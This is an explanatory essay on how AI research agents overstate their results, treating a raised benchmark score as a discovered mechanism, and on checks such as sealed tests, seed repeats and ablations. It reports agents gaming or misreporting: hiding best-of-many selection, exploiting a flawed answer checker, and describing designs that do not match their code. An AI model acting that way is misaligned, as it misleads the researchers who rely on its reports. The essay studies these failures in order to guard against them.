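# Overclaiming by AI research systems: when a better model or a found pattern is reported as a discovered mechanism

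## What an AI research system can claim, and what each claim needs as evidence

An AI research agent is a system built on a language model that plans, runs and reports research steps with little human direction. These agents now propose designs for other AI models, look for patterns in scientific data, choose laboratory experiments and write papers about the results. An overclaim is a claim that is stronger or broader than its tests support. Human scientists overclaim too, but overclaiming by research agents takes a fairly specific form. Many of these agents work by raising a score, and a higher score is easy to report as the discovery of a mechanism, or as a finding about biology, when nobody has tested either.

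### The research loop

The simplest research agents repeat one short loop. The agent reads a program and a goal, changes the program, runs it and checks the score. It keeps the change if the score went up and otherwise discards it, then tries another. Autoresearch, a small public code repository by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, runs this loop on a language model's training code. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) describes Autoresearch as running unattended overnight, giving each experiment a fixed time and recording every outcome. Fortune (2026) reported that in one two-day run, the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that sped up training. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, which trained 11% faster.

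That is a design improvement, meaning a change to a model or method that raises its score on a stated test, and the trial on a larger model is extra evidence for it. But the 11% was measured for all 20 changes together on one larger model, and it doesn't show why any of them works.

Many agents also write a report, but the loop that scores each change they make has no comparable check on their sentences. An agent that writes "the new layer captures long-range structure" gets no lower score if the sentence is false. To check such a claim, a reader needs the execution log, the full record of the agent's code, runs and intermediate results, including those missing from its report. These logs are often unavailable. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 runnable systems and found that 83% came with public code but only 38% with the random seeds or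 execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* that most of these systems use the same score to steer the search and to certify its result. An agent that makes hundreds of choices by one score will pick up changes that happen to suit that test. He and colleagues want a signal that is easy to compute for deciding what to try next, and separate evidence that is never used in the search for deciding what counts as a discovery. They cite an analysis of MLE-bench, a machine-learning engineering benchmark (a fixed task with fixed data and a scoring rule, used to compare methods). Agents submit whichever solution did best in their own validation. They would have won medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often if they had submitted the one that did best on the hidden test. Some of that gap is hindsight, since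 the top result on any test includes some luck on that test, but the solution that scores best in validation is often not the one that scores best on the hidden test.

### Code search, data analysis and automated laboratories

Research systems differ a good deal in what checks their output. Systems that search over code have a firm but narrow check, because running a program shows only what score it gets. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) presents Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to raise its score. A tree search keeps many versions and picks which to develop, so the system can back out of a dead end. ERA can be applied to any scientific task with a computable score.

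Agents that analyse data and state hypotheses produce written claims, which have no built-in test. Ding and colleagues find that report-writing data-science agents mostly grade their own work. Google's AI co-scientist ranks its biomedical hypotheses in a tournament, where a language model compares them and assigns Elo ratings, as in chess. A higher rating is a reason to test a hypothesis in the laboratory, but, as He and colleagues observe, it does not establish that the hypothesis is true.

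*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) defines automated or "self-driving" laboratories as those "in which robots run experiments chosen by an algorithm". Their results come from physical experiments, but someone still has to interpret the measurements and may do so incorrectly. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) gives the example of A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that made real inorganic compounds but later faced doubts about whether it had identified them correctly and whether they were new.

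### An invented example

The following example and its numbers are invented. A research agent starts with a model that predicts from a stretch of DNA how active its genes are. The agent tries 200 variants of the model, and the best one raises the correlation between predicted and measured activity from 0.800 to 0.812, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation is measured on held-out data, which researchers keep out of training and design choices and use only for the final test. The square of the correlation is roughly the share of the variation in gene activity that the predictions account for, and it rises from 64.0% to 65.9%.

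The winning variant has one obvious new part, a layer that lets the model combine information from distant parts of its input, which the agent calls an "enhancer contact module". Enhancers are stretches of DNA that raise the activity of a gene, often from far along the chromosome, and biologists are still working out how each one comes to act on the right gene. In its report, the agent claims to have discovered how this happens. It labels the data as held-out but does not say whether it also used them to pick the winner out of 200.

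That announcement claims more than a rise of 0.012 supports, though many useful improvements are small.

### Six levels of claim

Several separate claims lie between the number and the announcement.

| Claim | In the invented example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A higher score | The best variant scored 0.812 and the starting model 0.800 | Recorded runs of both models on the same data under the same scoring rule |
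| 2. A gain that holds on new data | The variant also predicts better for genes that played no part in the search | A test on truly held-out data, with enough repeat runs to rule out luck |
| 3. A gain due to a named component | The new layer produces the gain, rather than some other change in the same variant | An ablation: removing or switching one component at a time to see how much of the gain depends on it |
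| 4. A correct explanation of why the component helps | The layer helps because it links enhancer sequences to their genes | A prediction that rival explanations do not share, and a test of it |
| 5. A fact about biology | Enhancers in living cells find their genes in the way the agent describes | Experiments on cells that alter the enhancer and measure the gene, with controls |
| 6. A biological function or use | The contact matters to the organism, or a treatment can exploit it | Tests in the organism or in the intended use, including safety for a treatment |

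Each claim can be true while the next one down the table is false. A higher score may come from luck or from one easy dataset. Oh (2026), in *Position*, analysed ten benchmarks from public leaderboards. In more than half of the comparisons between top models, the higher-scoring model lacked at least one thing that readers take "better" to mean, such as a meaningful margin, a lead across most tasks, or a lead that survives the removal of a dataset. Agents can make scores more misleading by choosing which results to submit. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes an evaluation, InnovationEval, in which agents ran many near-identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset, mentioning this in passing or not at all. Without that selection, little of the claimed improvement remained.

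ERA is the real system most like the invented example, and it shows how much careful computation can establish. One of its tasks was to write a program that removes technical differences, or batch effects, between different laboratories' measurements of gene activity in single cells, while keeping the biological differences. Aygün and colleagues let ERA search on one dataset and reported results on others, about 1.75 million cells in all. The best program's overall score was 14% higher than that of the best published method. The program combined ComBat, an existing method that corrects batch differences across the data as a whole, with BBKNN, another existing method that links each cell to its nearest neighbours in the various batches. The researchers then modified both ERA's program and the published BBKNN by hand, and found that the ComBat step was critical to improving either.

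So the claim about a named component has decent support. The 14% figure is a little less certain, because the headline program was the best of about ten on those same test datasets. Aygün and colleagues also offer a plausible explanation for the gain, that ComBat removes broad batch differences and the neighbour step removes local ones. Adding and removing the ComBat step does not test that explanation, though. A component can keep helping after its first explanation has failed, as happened with batch normalization, a step that rescales signals inside a neural network. The result is a better way to clean up data about cells, not a finding about the cells themselves.

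The last gap in the table, between a biological fact and a use, is familiar from medicine. Google's co-scientist proposed existing drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and selected candidates were active against particular cancer cell lines in the laboratory. In Li's reading, this supports a claim about those cell lines under those conditions but falls well short of a clinically validated treatment. A similar gap, between what an enzyme does in a test tube and what it does for a living cell, matters for ART, the enzyme system Anthropic announced in September 2026.

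Li's ladder of claims has seven rungs, from proposing a hypothesis to supporting an application. Li thinks much of the current evidence from AI science systems falls between computational support and independent replication, while public descriptions tend to make higher claims about causal mechanism and practical use. Li bases this judgement on prominent examples, not a count. Li presents the ladder as a template that each field has to fill in. In mathematics, for example, a proof that a trusted checker accepts can support a theorem without experimental replication.

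A later claim in the table can be true even if an earlier one is false. If a laboratory deleted an enhancer and the gene fell silent, it would have learned something about biology even if the agent's result of 0.812 were a fluke. But the experiment would not show that the new layer works by representing enhancers. Starting around the fourth row, the claims are about a cell rather than a model, and a further test is needed to connect evidence about one to the other.

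The claim that an agent discovered a program needs evidence of what its experiments contributed, as well as evidence that the program works. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) considers an agent that runs 87 experiments and reports a program with a certain score. A sealed test can establish that the program is useful, but not that the experiments led to it, since a matched agent might have reached the same score from the initial data, public material and its own reasoning. The paper's protocol includes a randomized comparison to measure what the experimental feedback added.

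### What counts as a mechanism

The agent in the example claims a mechanism, and philosophers of science have a usable definition of that word. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". When one neuron sends a chemical signal to another, the entities include the neurons, the neurotransmitter molecules and the receptors. The first neuron releases the molecules, which diffuse across the gap and bind to receptors, and this changes the voltage of the receiving cell. These are the activities. Describing the mechanism means showing how each stage produces the next. The paper draws this as A→B→C, where the arrows stand for activities, and if nobody can specify the activity behind an arrow, the explanation has a gap there.

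The model in the invented example predicts activity from DNA sequence, but its correlation of 0.812 doesn't show any of the steps by which an enhancer comes to act on its gene. An account of that mechanism would have to specify what moves or binds, to what, and in which order.

A proposed mechanism also needs a test, and the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation suggests one. It is among the theories covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causation and Manipulability*. Very roughly, if C causes E, then changing C in the right way should change E. A barometer's reading goes along with storms because air pressure drives both, so setting the dial at random would do nothing to the weather. A change made in the right way can affect E only through C. If patients recover because taking any pill raises their hopes, handing out the drug changes how many recover even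 though the drug itself does nothing.

It is easy to make the same mistake with the invented module as with the pill. Deleting the module might drop the correlation back to 0.800 just because the model then has fewer adjustable parameters, whatever the module was doing with enhancers. A mechanism claim states why something works or happens, and predicts what changes when someone alters a named part. Even a precisely targeted change to the module can support a mechanism claim only about the model. The agent announced a biological claim, about what happens in cells or organisms, and supporting that requires altering an enhancer in a cell.

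Current agents seem prone to confusing prediction with mechanism. *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 26 problems from six sciences, each with an environment to experiment in, and asked for an explanation and a program that implements it. The researchers scored the program on its predictions for held-out test data. Separately, AI judges answered 306 yes-or-no questions, which the researchers had written with specialists, about what a good mechanism should explain. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT 6 Astra both scored 47.4% on prediction, compared with 48.8% for the existing human solutions. On the questions about mechanism, they scored 42.4% and 29.4% respectively, compared with 69.7% for the human solutions.

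The gap is probably real, but its size is hard to interpret. The questions draw partly on published human work, which must favour the human solutions, and the agents had only four hours per problem. On the other hand, specialists who reviewed some submissions found some of the AI judges' verdicts too generous, which would make the gap look smaller. A limit like this can also go out of date quickly, and Gusev and Bernal Neira treat any such result as evidence about one model on one date.

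The specialists noted that, on a neuroscience task about zigzag foraging, an agent adjusted the strength of the connections between neurons until the response matched the target, then presented the tuned result as the mechanism. This showed that some setting of the connections could reproduce the behaviour, but not that the animal's nervous system uses that setting.

### Wishful names

The invented report persuades readers largely through the phrase "enhancer contact module", before it gives any argument. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticised such names as wishful mnemonics. In a passage quoted in Mitchell (2021), *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, he wrote that a researcher who names the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND is begging the question and may mislead a lot of people, "most prominently himself". McDermott suggested that the researcher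 name the loop G0034 instead and see if he can convince anyone that G0034 implements some part of understanding. Mitchell finds the same habit in the names of benchmarks. When a program beats people on a "reading comprehension" dataset, the result shows only that it did better on that dataset, but headlines then say that computers read better than humans.

McDermott's remedy works well on the invented case. If we call the new layer L7, the finding becomes "a variant with L7 scored 0.812, and the starting model scored 0.800", which is all the experiment showed. The words "enhancer" and "contact" came from the agent's idea of what the layer might be doing. Nobody checked whether the layer responds to enhancers, and the model received no data about contact between an enhancer and a gene, which is a physical event in the cell nucleus.

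A suggestive name is acceptable in a code file. If the agent built a layer to imitate enhancer contact, the name records that intention and is easier for engineers to remember than L7. In a title or an abstract, however, readers can't tell whether the name describes a design intention or a result. The risk is greater with an agent than with a research group, because one system may propose the component, name it and write the report, with no colleague to ask what evidence supports the name. Aygün and colleagues labelled their best program "BBKNN (TS)", after the method it builds on and the tree search that found it, so readers won't mistake the name for a discovery about cells.

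## Checking that a benchmark gain is real and finding which change caused it

In the invented example, the agent reports that a new layer raised the correlation from 0.800 to 0.812. The agent is claiming both that the score rose and that the layer caused the increase. A researcher can check both claims in five steps.

1. Seal a final test set before the search begins.
2. Repeat the important runs with different random seeds.
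3. Count every variant that the agent tried.
4. Compare the winner with simple baselines that have had as much tuning.
5. Run an ablation.

The ablation comes last because an ablation of a lucky score only divides up the luck.

### Sealing the test set

Nobody, human or agent, should see a score on the sealed data until the design is final. Data labeled "held-out" may not meet this condition. If the agent used them to compare its 200 variants, they served as validation data, meaning data used to pick the best variant, and the researcher needs new genes for the final test.

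*EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026) follows this rule for image classifiers. Language models propose and code neural-network designs, and the search builds a family tree of the results using only training and validation data. When the search ends, a fixed rule picks three designs, which the researchers train from scratch and score on the official test images. They report an error of 2.05 ± 0.06% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and 15.09 ± 0.22% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. Quoting only the best of the three would exaggerate the CIFAR-10 result only slightly, because the best of three equally good designs beats their average by about 0.85 standard deviations, or 0.05 percentage points if the ±0.06 is the spread between runs. The test images may still have influenced the designs indirectly, since the CIFAR-10 test set has been public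 since 2009 and language models are trained on a great deal of text about what scores well on it.

The scoring program needs protection too. Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer, an agent that wrote code for graphics processors, reported speed-ups that came partly from a flaw in the program checking its answers. *ArchEval* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of chip-design tasks for agents, keeps the official simulator, its workloads and the baseline designs outside the agent's workspace. The agent can experiment with its own copy of the simulator where the task allows, but only the isolated simulator produces an official score.

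### Data leakage

Data leakage can make a test result wrong even when the test set is sealed. It happens when information about the test answers reaches a model, or whoever is choosing the model, by a route that won't exist in real use. Typical routes are duplicates that appear in both training and test data, and preprocessing that uses the whole dataset before it is split. An input such as a prescription can also stand in for the answer, if doctors write it only after making the diagnosis the model is supposed to predict.

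In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected reviews in which researchers had found leakage in their own fields. The reviews covered 17 fields and 294 affected papers. The count includes only errors that someone had already caught, so it gives neither a rate nor an upper limit. Kapoor and Narayanan also reanalyzed a set of papers on predicting civil wars, in which complex machine-learning models had appeared to beat logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. Once they corrected the leaks, the complex models did not perform meaningfully better.

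In the invented example, information can leak between the training and test data in a way that is easy to miss. Besides adding the new layer, the winning variant takes in a longer stretch of DNA around each gene than the starting model, a change the agent barely mentions in its report. If the researcher assigns genes to training and test data at random, neighbouring genes end up on both sides of the split. Their stretches of DNA overlap, and their activity is often similar. Longer stretches overlap more, so the longer-input variant would benefit most from the leak. Splitting by whole chromosomes removes the overlap. Near-identical copies of a gene on different chromosomes should also go on the same side of the split.

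Data that arrive over time have to be split by date. Aygün and colleagues tested ERA, Google's program-writing system, on forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States. For each forecasting period, ERA chose a model using the preceding six weeks, so later weeks could not influence the choice. Its average error score was 26, against 29 for the expert teams' combined forecast. But this was a retrospective test on the data as they stood on May 1, 2025, while the expert teams had submitted their forecasts live. If hospitals had corrected their early figures in the meantime, ERA had more accurate data than the teams did. I still think it is a good forecasting result, but a live season would be a fairer comparison.

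 Leakage is also one of the faults that Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah looked for in their tests of AI scientist systems.

### Seeds, and the best of 200

A random seed sets a model's initial weights and the order in which it sees its training data. The researcher trains the starting model many times with different seeds, and its scores average 0.800 with a standard deviation of 0.004. If none of the agent's 200 variants is truly better than the starting model, their scores are 200 draws from the same distribution, and the agent reports the highest.

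For independent draws from a normal distribution, the expected gap between the highest draw and the average depends only on the number of draws and the standard deviation.

| Variants tried | Expected lead of the best, in standard deviations | Expected lead in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.006 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.009 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.013 |

So we would expect an agent that had found nothing to report about 0.811. The actual lead of 0.012 is three standard deviations. A single variant, named in advance, would have a lead that large by chance about once in 740 attempts, but the best of 200 would have one about one time in four. To be significant at the usual 5% level, the best of 200 would have to score about 0.814.

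The calculation assumes that the variants are independent, but an agent's variants are usually edits of one another. Their scores therefore tend to move together, which makes the expected lead somewhat smaller. The reported number of variants is more often too low than too high, because reports tend to omit crashed runs, abandoned settings and alternative scoring rules, so the execution log is a better source for it.

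A loop that keeps every change that beats the current best score can show a gain even if none of the changes has any effect. Scores vary by chance, so the loop ends with the highest score it happened to get and a design full of useless changes.

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) ran such a loop for about ten weeks. They gave one agent an unusual image classifier to improve and let it choose roughly a hundred experiments, one at a time. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 69.67% to 96.59% over 23 accepted changes. Six of those changes added 0.05 percentage points or less, including one that added 0.01. If accuracy was measured on CIFAR-10's usual 10,000 test images, a gain of 0.01 points means one more image classified correctly. The agent later discarded a different change that had also added 0.01 points.

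Safdar and Saadeldin did not repeat every accepted change with new seeds. They suggested checking sensitivity to seeds in their written brief to the agent, but the agent never proposed it. Noise can't explain the total gain of 26.92 points, but it could easily explain several of the last small steps.

### Retesting the winner

For the invented variant, the researcher should rerun the comparison instead of relying on 0.812. The researcher trains the starting model and the winner ten times each, using the same seed for both models in each pair, and scores them on the sealed genes. The winner is better by 0.005 on average, and the ten differences have a standard deviation of 0.004. The standard error of the average is 0.004/√10, or about 0.0013, so the gain is nearly four standard errors above zero, with a 95% interval from about 0.002 to 0.008.

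So the gain is real but small, less than half of what the agent announced. This is common, because a variant that wins a large search is usually both somewhat better and somewhat lucky.

Pairing the seeds makes the test more sensitive. The difference between the scores of two independent runs would have a standard deviation of √2 × 0.004, or about 0.0057. Runs that share a seed share some of their random variation, which cancels when the researcher subtracts one score from the other.

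Running more seeds would not show how much the result depends on the choice of test genes, because all twenty runs use the same ones. The standard error of a correlation r measured on n genes is roughly (1 − r²)/√n. If there are 2,000 test genes, that gives 0.36/44.7, or 0.008, which is larger than the whole gain. Much of this error cancels when the models are compared, since both are tested on the same easy and hard genes, but the researcher has to measure how much. The usual method is the bootstrap, in which the researcher draws a new test set from the existing one with replacement, recomputes both correlations, and repeats this a thousand times to see how much the difference varies. Neighbouring genes resemble one another, so it is safer to draw whole blocks of chromosome than single genes. The resulting interval covers only other genes of the same kind, measured in the same way. Testing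 whether the gain holds in another cell type requires new data.

### Tuned baselines

The agent had 200 attempts at improving its design, while the starting model had none. A fair comparison would give the starting model a similar number of attempts at tuning its settings, such as the learning rate and the length of training. A much simpler method is also worth including, in case it does just as well as either model.

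Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, list the failure to identify the source of gains as one of four bad habits in the field. Papers credit a new architecture when the improvement came from better tuning. In one of their examples, papers on a series of newer language-model architectures had each reported progress over the LSTM, a network design from 1997, but when Melis and colleagues tuned all the models equally well, the plain LSTM performed best. Lipton and Steinhardt also criticize papers that make several changes at once without an ablation. The list of changes makes the work look more thorough, but readers can't tell which change mattered.

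One ArchEval task was to design an accelerator that computes inside its memory. GPT-5.5, working through OpenAI's Codex tool, wrote a script that tried many combinations of settings in the simulator and found a permitted design 18.75 times as good as the baseline on the task's measure. In a version of the task that looked easier, with a prepared workflow but less access to the simulator's code, the same agent only equalled the baseline. The 18.75-fold improvement is real within the simulator, but because a sweep of settings was enough to achieve it, its size partly reflects how much room the baseline left for improvement. Wang and colleagues say their baselines are credible reference points, not the best possible designs.

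### Ablation and its arithmetic

The retest established a gain of 0.005 for a variant with two changes, the "enhancer contact module" and the longer input. To separate their effects, the researcher trains all four combinations. The first row below gives the invented results, and the other two rows give alternatives that would have produced the same headline result.

| | Neither change | Module only | Longer input only | Both |
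|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented result | 0.800 | 0.801 | 0.804 | 0.805 |
| Each change needs the other | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.805 |
| Either change is enough | 0.800 | 0.805 | 0.805 | 0.805 |

In the invented result, the module alone adds 0.001 and the longer input alone adds 0.004. Together they add 0.005, the sum of the two, so four-fifths of the gain comes from the longer input, which the agent barely mentioned. The module's 0.001 is smaller than the standard error of about 0.0013, so it is indistinguishable from zero.

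The other rows show why removing one component at a time can mislead. If each change works only with the other, removing either one loses the whole 0.005 gain, and a careless researcher could credit each with 100% of it. If either change is enough on its own, removing one loses nothing, so neither seems to matter. In both cases the changes interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. The size of the interaction is the score with both changes, minus the two scores with one change, plus the score with neither. For the invented result, that is 0.805 − 0.801 − 0.804 + 0.800, which is zero.

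Interactions are hard to measure precisely. The formula combines four averages, so with ten unpaired runs of each model its standard error is about 0.0025, twice that of a single average. Halving it would take four times as many runs. The number of combinations also doubles with every added component, and training all 1,024 combinations of ten components is impractical. A reasonable compromise is to test the components named in the claim, both alone and together with the components they seem most likely to depend on.

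All four models need the same tuning effort, because a learning rate that suits the short input may be wrong for the long one. Training also needs to be matched, either by time or by number of examples. A model with a longer input does more computing per example, so it sees fewer examples in the same time and uses more computing on the same number of examples. Either comparison can be useful if the report states which one was made. A good control for the module is a plain layer with the same number of adjustable parameters, which shows whether an ordinary extra layer would have done as well.

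### One component, two very different effects

The CIFAR-10 study illustrates how much a change's measured contribution depends on when it is tested. The agent's first accepted change added a feedforward sublayer, a small network that follows the attention step in most transformers. Accuracy rose from 69.67% to 91.08%. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute 21.41 of the 26.92 percentage points gained, or 79.5%, to this change.

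Much later, with accuracy at 95.10%, the agent tried a network without the sublayer, and accuracy fell by only 1.07 points. This run is labeled "Deep pure CA" (channel attention) in the agent's log, which suggests that the network was also made deeper to compensate, so this may not be a clean removal. Still, the difference between 21.41 and 1.07 points is too large to ignore. It probably arose because other parts added in the meantime could do much of the same work.

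Both numbers are correct, but the first measures the gain from adding the sublayer to a weak early network, while the second measures the loss from removing it from a later, stronger one. The shares add up to 100% because each change is measured against the best design so far, so the shares, including the four-fifths figure, depend on the order in which the agent tried the changes. The network also grew from 1.72 million to 5.81 million parameters during the search, so some of the total gain may be due to size.

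To its credit, the agent usually followed an accepted change with an ablation, without a prompt from the researchers. Right after adding the sublayer throughout the network, it tried the sublayer in only the last of the three stages. That version reached 89.97%, so the last stage alone was enough for 20.30 of the 21.41 points gained.

The agent was less careful about applying its findings to a new dataset and network. On CIFAR-10, switching off Mixup, a technique that trains on blends of two images, had gained 0.68 points. On CIFAR-100, with a larger network, switching a mild version of it back on gained 0.77. The better choice also reversed for two other training settings, and the agent rechecked its earlier choices only after the researchers told it to. The training protocols also differed somewhat between the two datasets, so the number of classes and the size of the network may not fully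 explain the reversals.

### New mechanisms or new combinations

An ablation can show that a component matters without showing that it is new. Wang and colleagues checked whether submissions were new in the six ArchEval tasks that ask for program code, such as a rule for predicting which way a program will branch. Four agents each attempted the six tasks at three levels of support, which gave 72 submissions. A submission counted as new only if it went beyond combining up to three known methods and tuning their parameters, and one of the 72 did.

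That one was GPT-5.5's rule for choosing which data to discard from a processor's fast memory. The standard rule discards the data that has gone unused longest. GPT-5.5's rule chose nearly at random by scrambling memory addresses, with two improvised adjustments, and performed 0.91 times as well as the standard rule. Random choice ignores the information about recent use that makes the standard rule work.

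The audit has clear weaknesses. The judge was a language model, Gemma 4 31B, which was also one of the four agents under test. Each agent had one run per task and level of support, and newer models have since overtaken all four. But the judge would have to be wrong about many submissions to change the overall finding. With a prepared workflow and repeated feedback, all four agents did match or beat the baselines on average, three of them by around 70%. Most of the good designs combined known ideas, as many good human designs do. The CIFAR-10 agent worked similarly, and Safdar and Saadeldin compare it to a well-read research assistant that selects and adapts published ideas.

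Wang and colleagues also found a submission whose description did not match its code. The agent's design document described a branch predictor with a single table of past outcomes, but the program it submitted contained two predictors and a third component that chose between them. An ablation planned from the document would have tested a design that never ran, so the list of components to ablate has to come from the code.

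### The case for transferable principles

HypoExplore is the best evidence that agents can do more than collect lucky tweaks. *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (Koo, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system searches for small image classifiers by testing explicit hypotheses. Each hypothesis states a design choice, its expected effect, a reason and a result that would disprove it. The system updates a confidence score for each hypothesis after every experiment. Starting from five separate designs, it reached 94.11% accuracy on CIFAR-10 over 50 rounds.

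The hypotheses seemed to transfer between lines of designs. When the system applied a hypothesis outside the line it came from, accuracy improved in 65% of 171 uses, compared with 57% of 93 uses within the original line. The difference is within chance, so there is no sign that hypotheses work less well outside their original line. Confidence scores were also somewhat informative. Hypotheses with scores between 0.25 and 0.5 predicted the direction of the change correctly 58% of the time, and those above 0.75 did so 80% of the time, although these groups had only 24 and 30 cases.

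The winning network also performed well on other datasets, scoring 72.6% on CIFAR-100 and 58.1% on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of photographs. Both scores are within 0.4 points of those of MobileNet V3, a human-designed network, even though the new network has only 0.9 million parameters to MobileNet V3's 2.5 million. This is decent evidence that the design is useful.

The evidence for the principles is weaker, mainly because there is no good baseline to compare the 65% with. Some of the parent designs were very poor, and almost any sensible edit will improve a network that gets 19% of images right. The system also tunes the training settings of each new network, so part of an improvement may come from tuning. A better test would be to apply randomly chosen hypotheses to the same parent designs and count how often they help.

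One of the system's feedback agents looked at test images that a network had misclassified, and its comments shaped later designs, so the CIFAR-10 score did not come from held-out data. The choice of starting point also makes the gain look larger. Koo and colleagues describe an evolution from 18.91% to 94.11%, but the best of the five starting designs already scored 81.2%.

A more basic problem is that the winning network's printed code doesn't match its name. The network is named after "global shape tokens", a few learned vectors that are supposed to gather information from the whole image and send it back to every position. In the code, the module adds a learned vector to each position based only on that position's own features. In the last stage there is only one such vector, so every position in every image receives the same addition. The rest is a small residual network, a long-established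 type of image classifier.

The module might still help, but not by routing information across the image. The ablations in the paper's main results remove parts of the search system, such as its memory of hypotheses, so they don't test the module. Testing it would mean training the same residual network without the module, with equal tuning and several seeds. The hypothesis behind the module had three results in its favour and two against, and a confidence of 0.601. Koo and colleagues discuss it among the confirmed hypotheses, though their threshold for confirmation is 0.7.

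### What Google's benchmark result validates

ERA's work on merging single-cell datasets passes more of these checks. Aygün and colleagues had ERA write 87 programs for the task, some from published methods, some from pairs of methods and some from ideas that other AI systems proposed. Forty of them scored higher than every published method on the July 2025 leaderboard of OpenProblems, a public benchmark for single-cell analysis.

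ERA searched on a separate dataset, so the hundreds of attempts inside each search could not inflate the scores on the benchmark's six datasets. In the search that produced the best program, for instance, the ComBat step first appeared at attempt 429. The remaining possible source of inflation is selection among the 87 finished programs.

The top program's 14% lead is better evidence than the count of 40, because programs exactly as good as the best published method could beat that method up to half the time by luck. The top program also equalled or beat the published version of its base method on all six datasets and on 11 of 13 measures. Repeat searches gave largely consistent results. ERA's programs stayed ahead even when the researchers tuned the settings of the existing methods, which answers the objection about weak baselines. However, the scoring may have helped ERA's programs, because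 a method receives zero for any measure that cannot be computed. Some published methods may have lost points for failing to run on a dataset rather than for merging it badly.

The researchers also checked whether the tree search caused the gain by comparing 128 steps of search with asking a language model for 1,000 programs and keeping the best. On this task, search scored higher with four of the five language models they tried. With GPT-5, the 1,000 single attempts scored slightly higher, 0.674 against 0.667. Scores typically varied by about 0.01 between experiments, so that difference and search's small lead with Claude Sonnet 4.6 could both be noise. The other three leads, at around 0.02, are more convincing.

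A time-series result in the same paper was less protected against overfitting. ERA repeatedly revised a single general-purpose forecasting program to raise its average score across the whole benchmark. Unless that average excluded the test portions, the final score mostly measures how well the program fits those particular datasets.

The single-cell result validates the fairly specific claim that programs ERA chose on one dataset merged six other datasets better than the published methods did, by the benchmark's 13 measures. Dorfman and Brenner (2026), in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*, announced that Nature published the work in May 2026, but publication doesn't widen what the tests covered. Aygün and colleagues distinguish optimizing predictive models from scientific discovery, which they say requires reasoning about theories and causal mechanisms. They say their system goes beyond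 optimization and towards discovery, but the leaderboard scores can't support that claim.

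## Testing the explanation of why a design works

An ablation can show that a component produces a gain, but the reason for the gain is a separate claim that needs its own test. Explanations that come with a successful design often go untested, because readers see the design work and accept the explanation too. Human researchers made this mistake with one of the most widely used components in deep learning.

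### Batch normalization

A neural network learns in small steps. At each step the training program runs a batch of examples through the layers and then adjusts every layer's parameters. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, added an operation that rescales the signals between layers. For each signal x, the network takes the mean and standard deviation over the current batch and replaces x with

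y = γ × (x − mean) / (standard deviation) + β

The network learns γ and β during training, so it can undo the rescaling where that helps. With this operation, an image classifier reached the same accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps. An ensemble of these networks beat the best published result on ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark.

Ioffe and Szegedy also proposed an explanation for why batch normalization worked. When the early layers change, the inputs to the later layers change too, so the later layers have to keep readjusting. They called this "internal covariate shift" and argued that fixing the mean and spread of each signal would reduce it. The explanation is plausible, and it became the standard one. An ablation could not have shown it was wrong, because removing batch normalization slows training whatever the reason it helps.

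The explanation rests on two claims, that the shift slows training and that batch normalization reduces the shift. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested both in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 without batch normalization, with it, and with it plus random noise added right after each normalization. The noise changed the mean and spread of the signals at every training step. If batch normalization worked by keeping the signals stable, the noise should have removed the benefit. But the noisy network trained almost as well as the one with plain batch normalization, and much better than the one without normalization, even though its signals were less stable than the unnormalized network's.

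This experiment is open to objection because random noise differs somewhat from the drift that parameter updates cause, but Santurkar and colleagues also measured that drift more directly. They computed a layer's next adjustment before and after the earlier layers had updated, and compared the two. By this measure, networks with batch normalization often had as much internal covariate shift as those without it, or more.

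Batch normalization remained in use even though its original explanation did not hold up. Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that it makes the training error change more smoothly as the parameters change, which allows larger steps. They supported this with measurements and a proof, but their explanation also has limits. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019) notes that the smoothing appears in relatively shallow networks, while very deep networks with batch normalization cannot be trained. *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (2019) attributes this kind of failure to stacking many batch normalization layers, which makes the training signal explode. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) concludes that the original explanation seems invalid, but adds that machine-learning papers make thousands of similarly vague claims every year.

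### The particle-detector study

In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) looked for the same problem in research agents. The agents had a simulator of a light detector buried in ice. A fast charged particle gives off a faint flash, called Cherenkov light, as it passes through the ice. A muon travels in a long straight line, whereas an electron quickly sets off a compact shower of other particles. The agents had to find out whether the arrival times of the light at a single detector can be used to tell muons from electrons.

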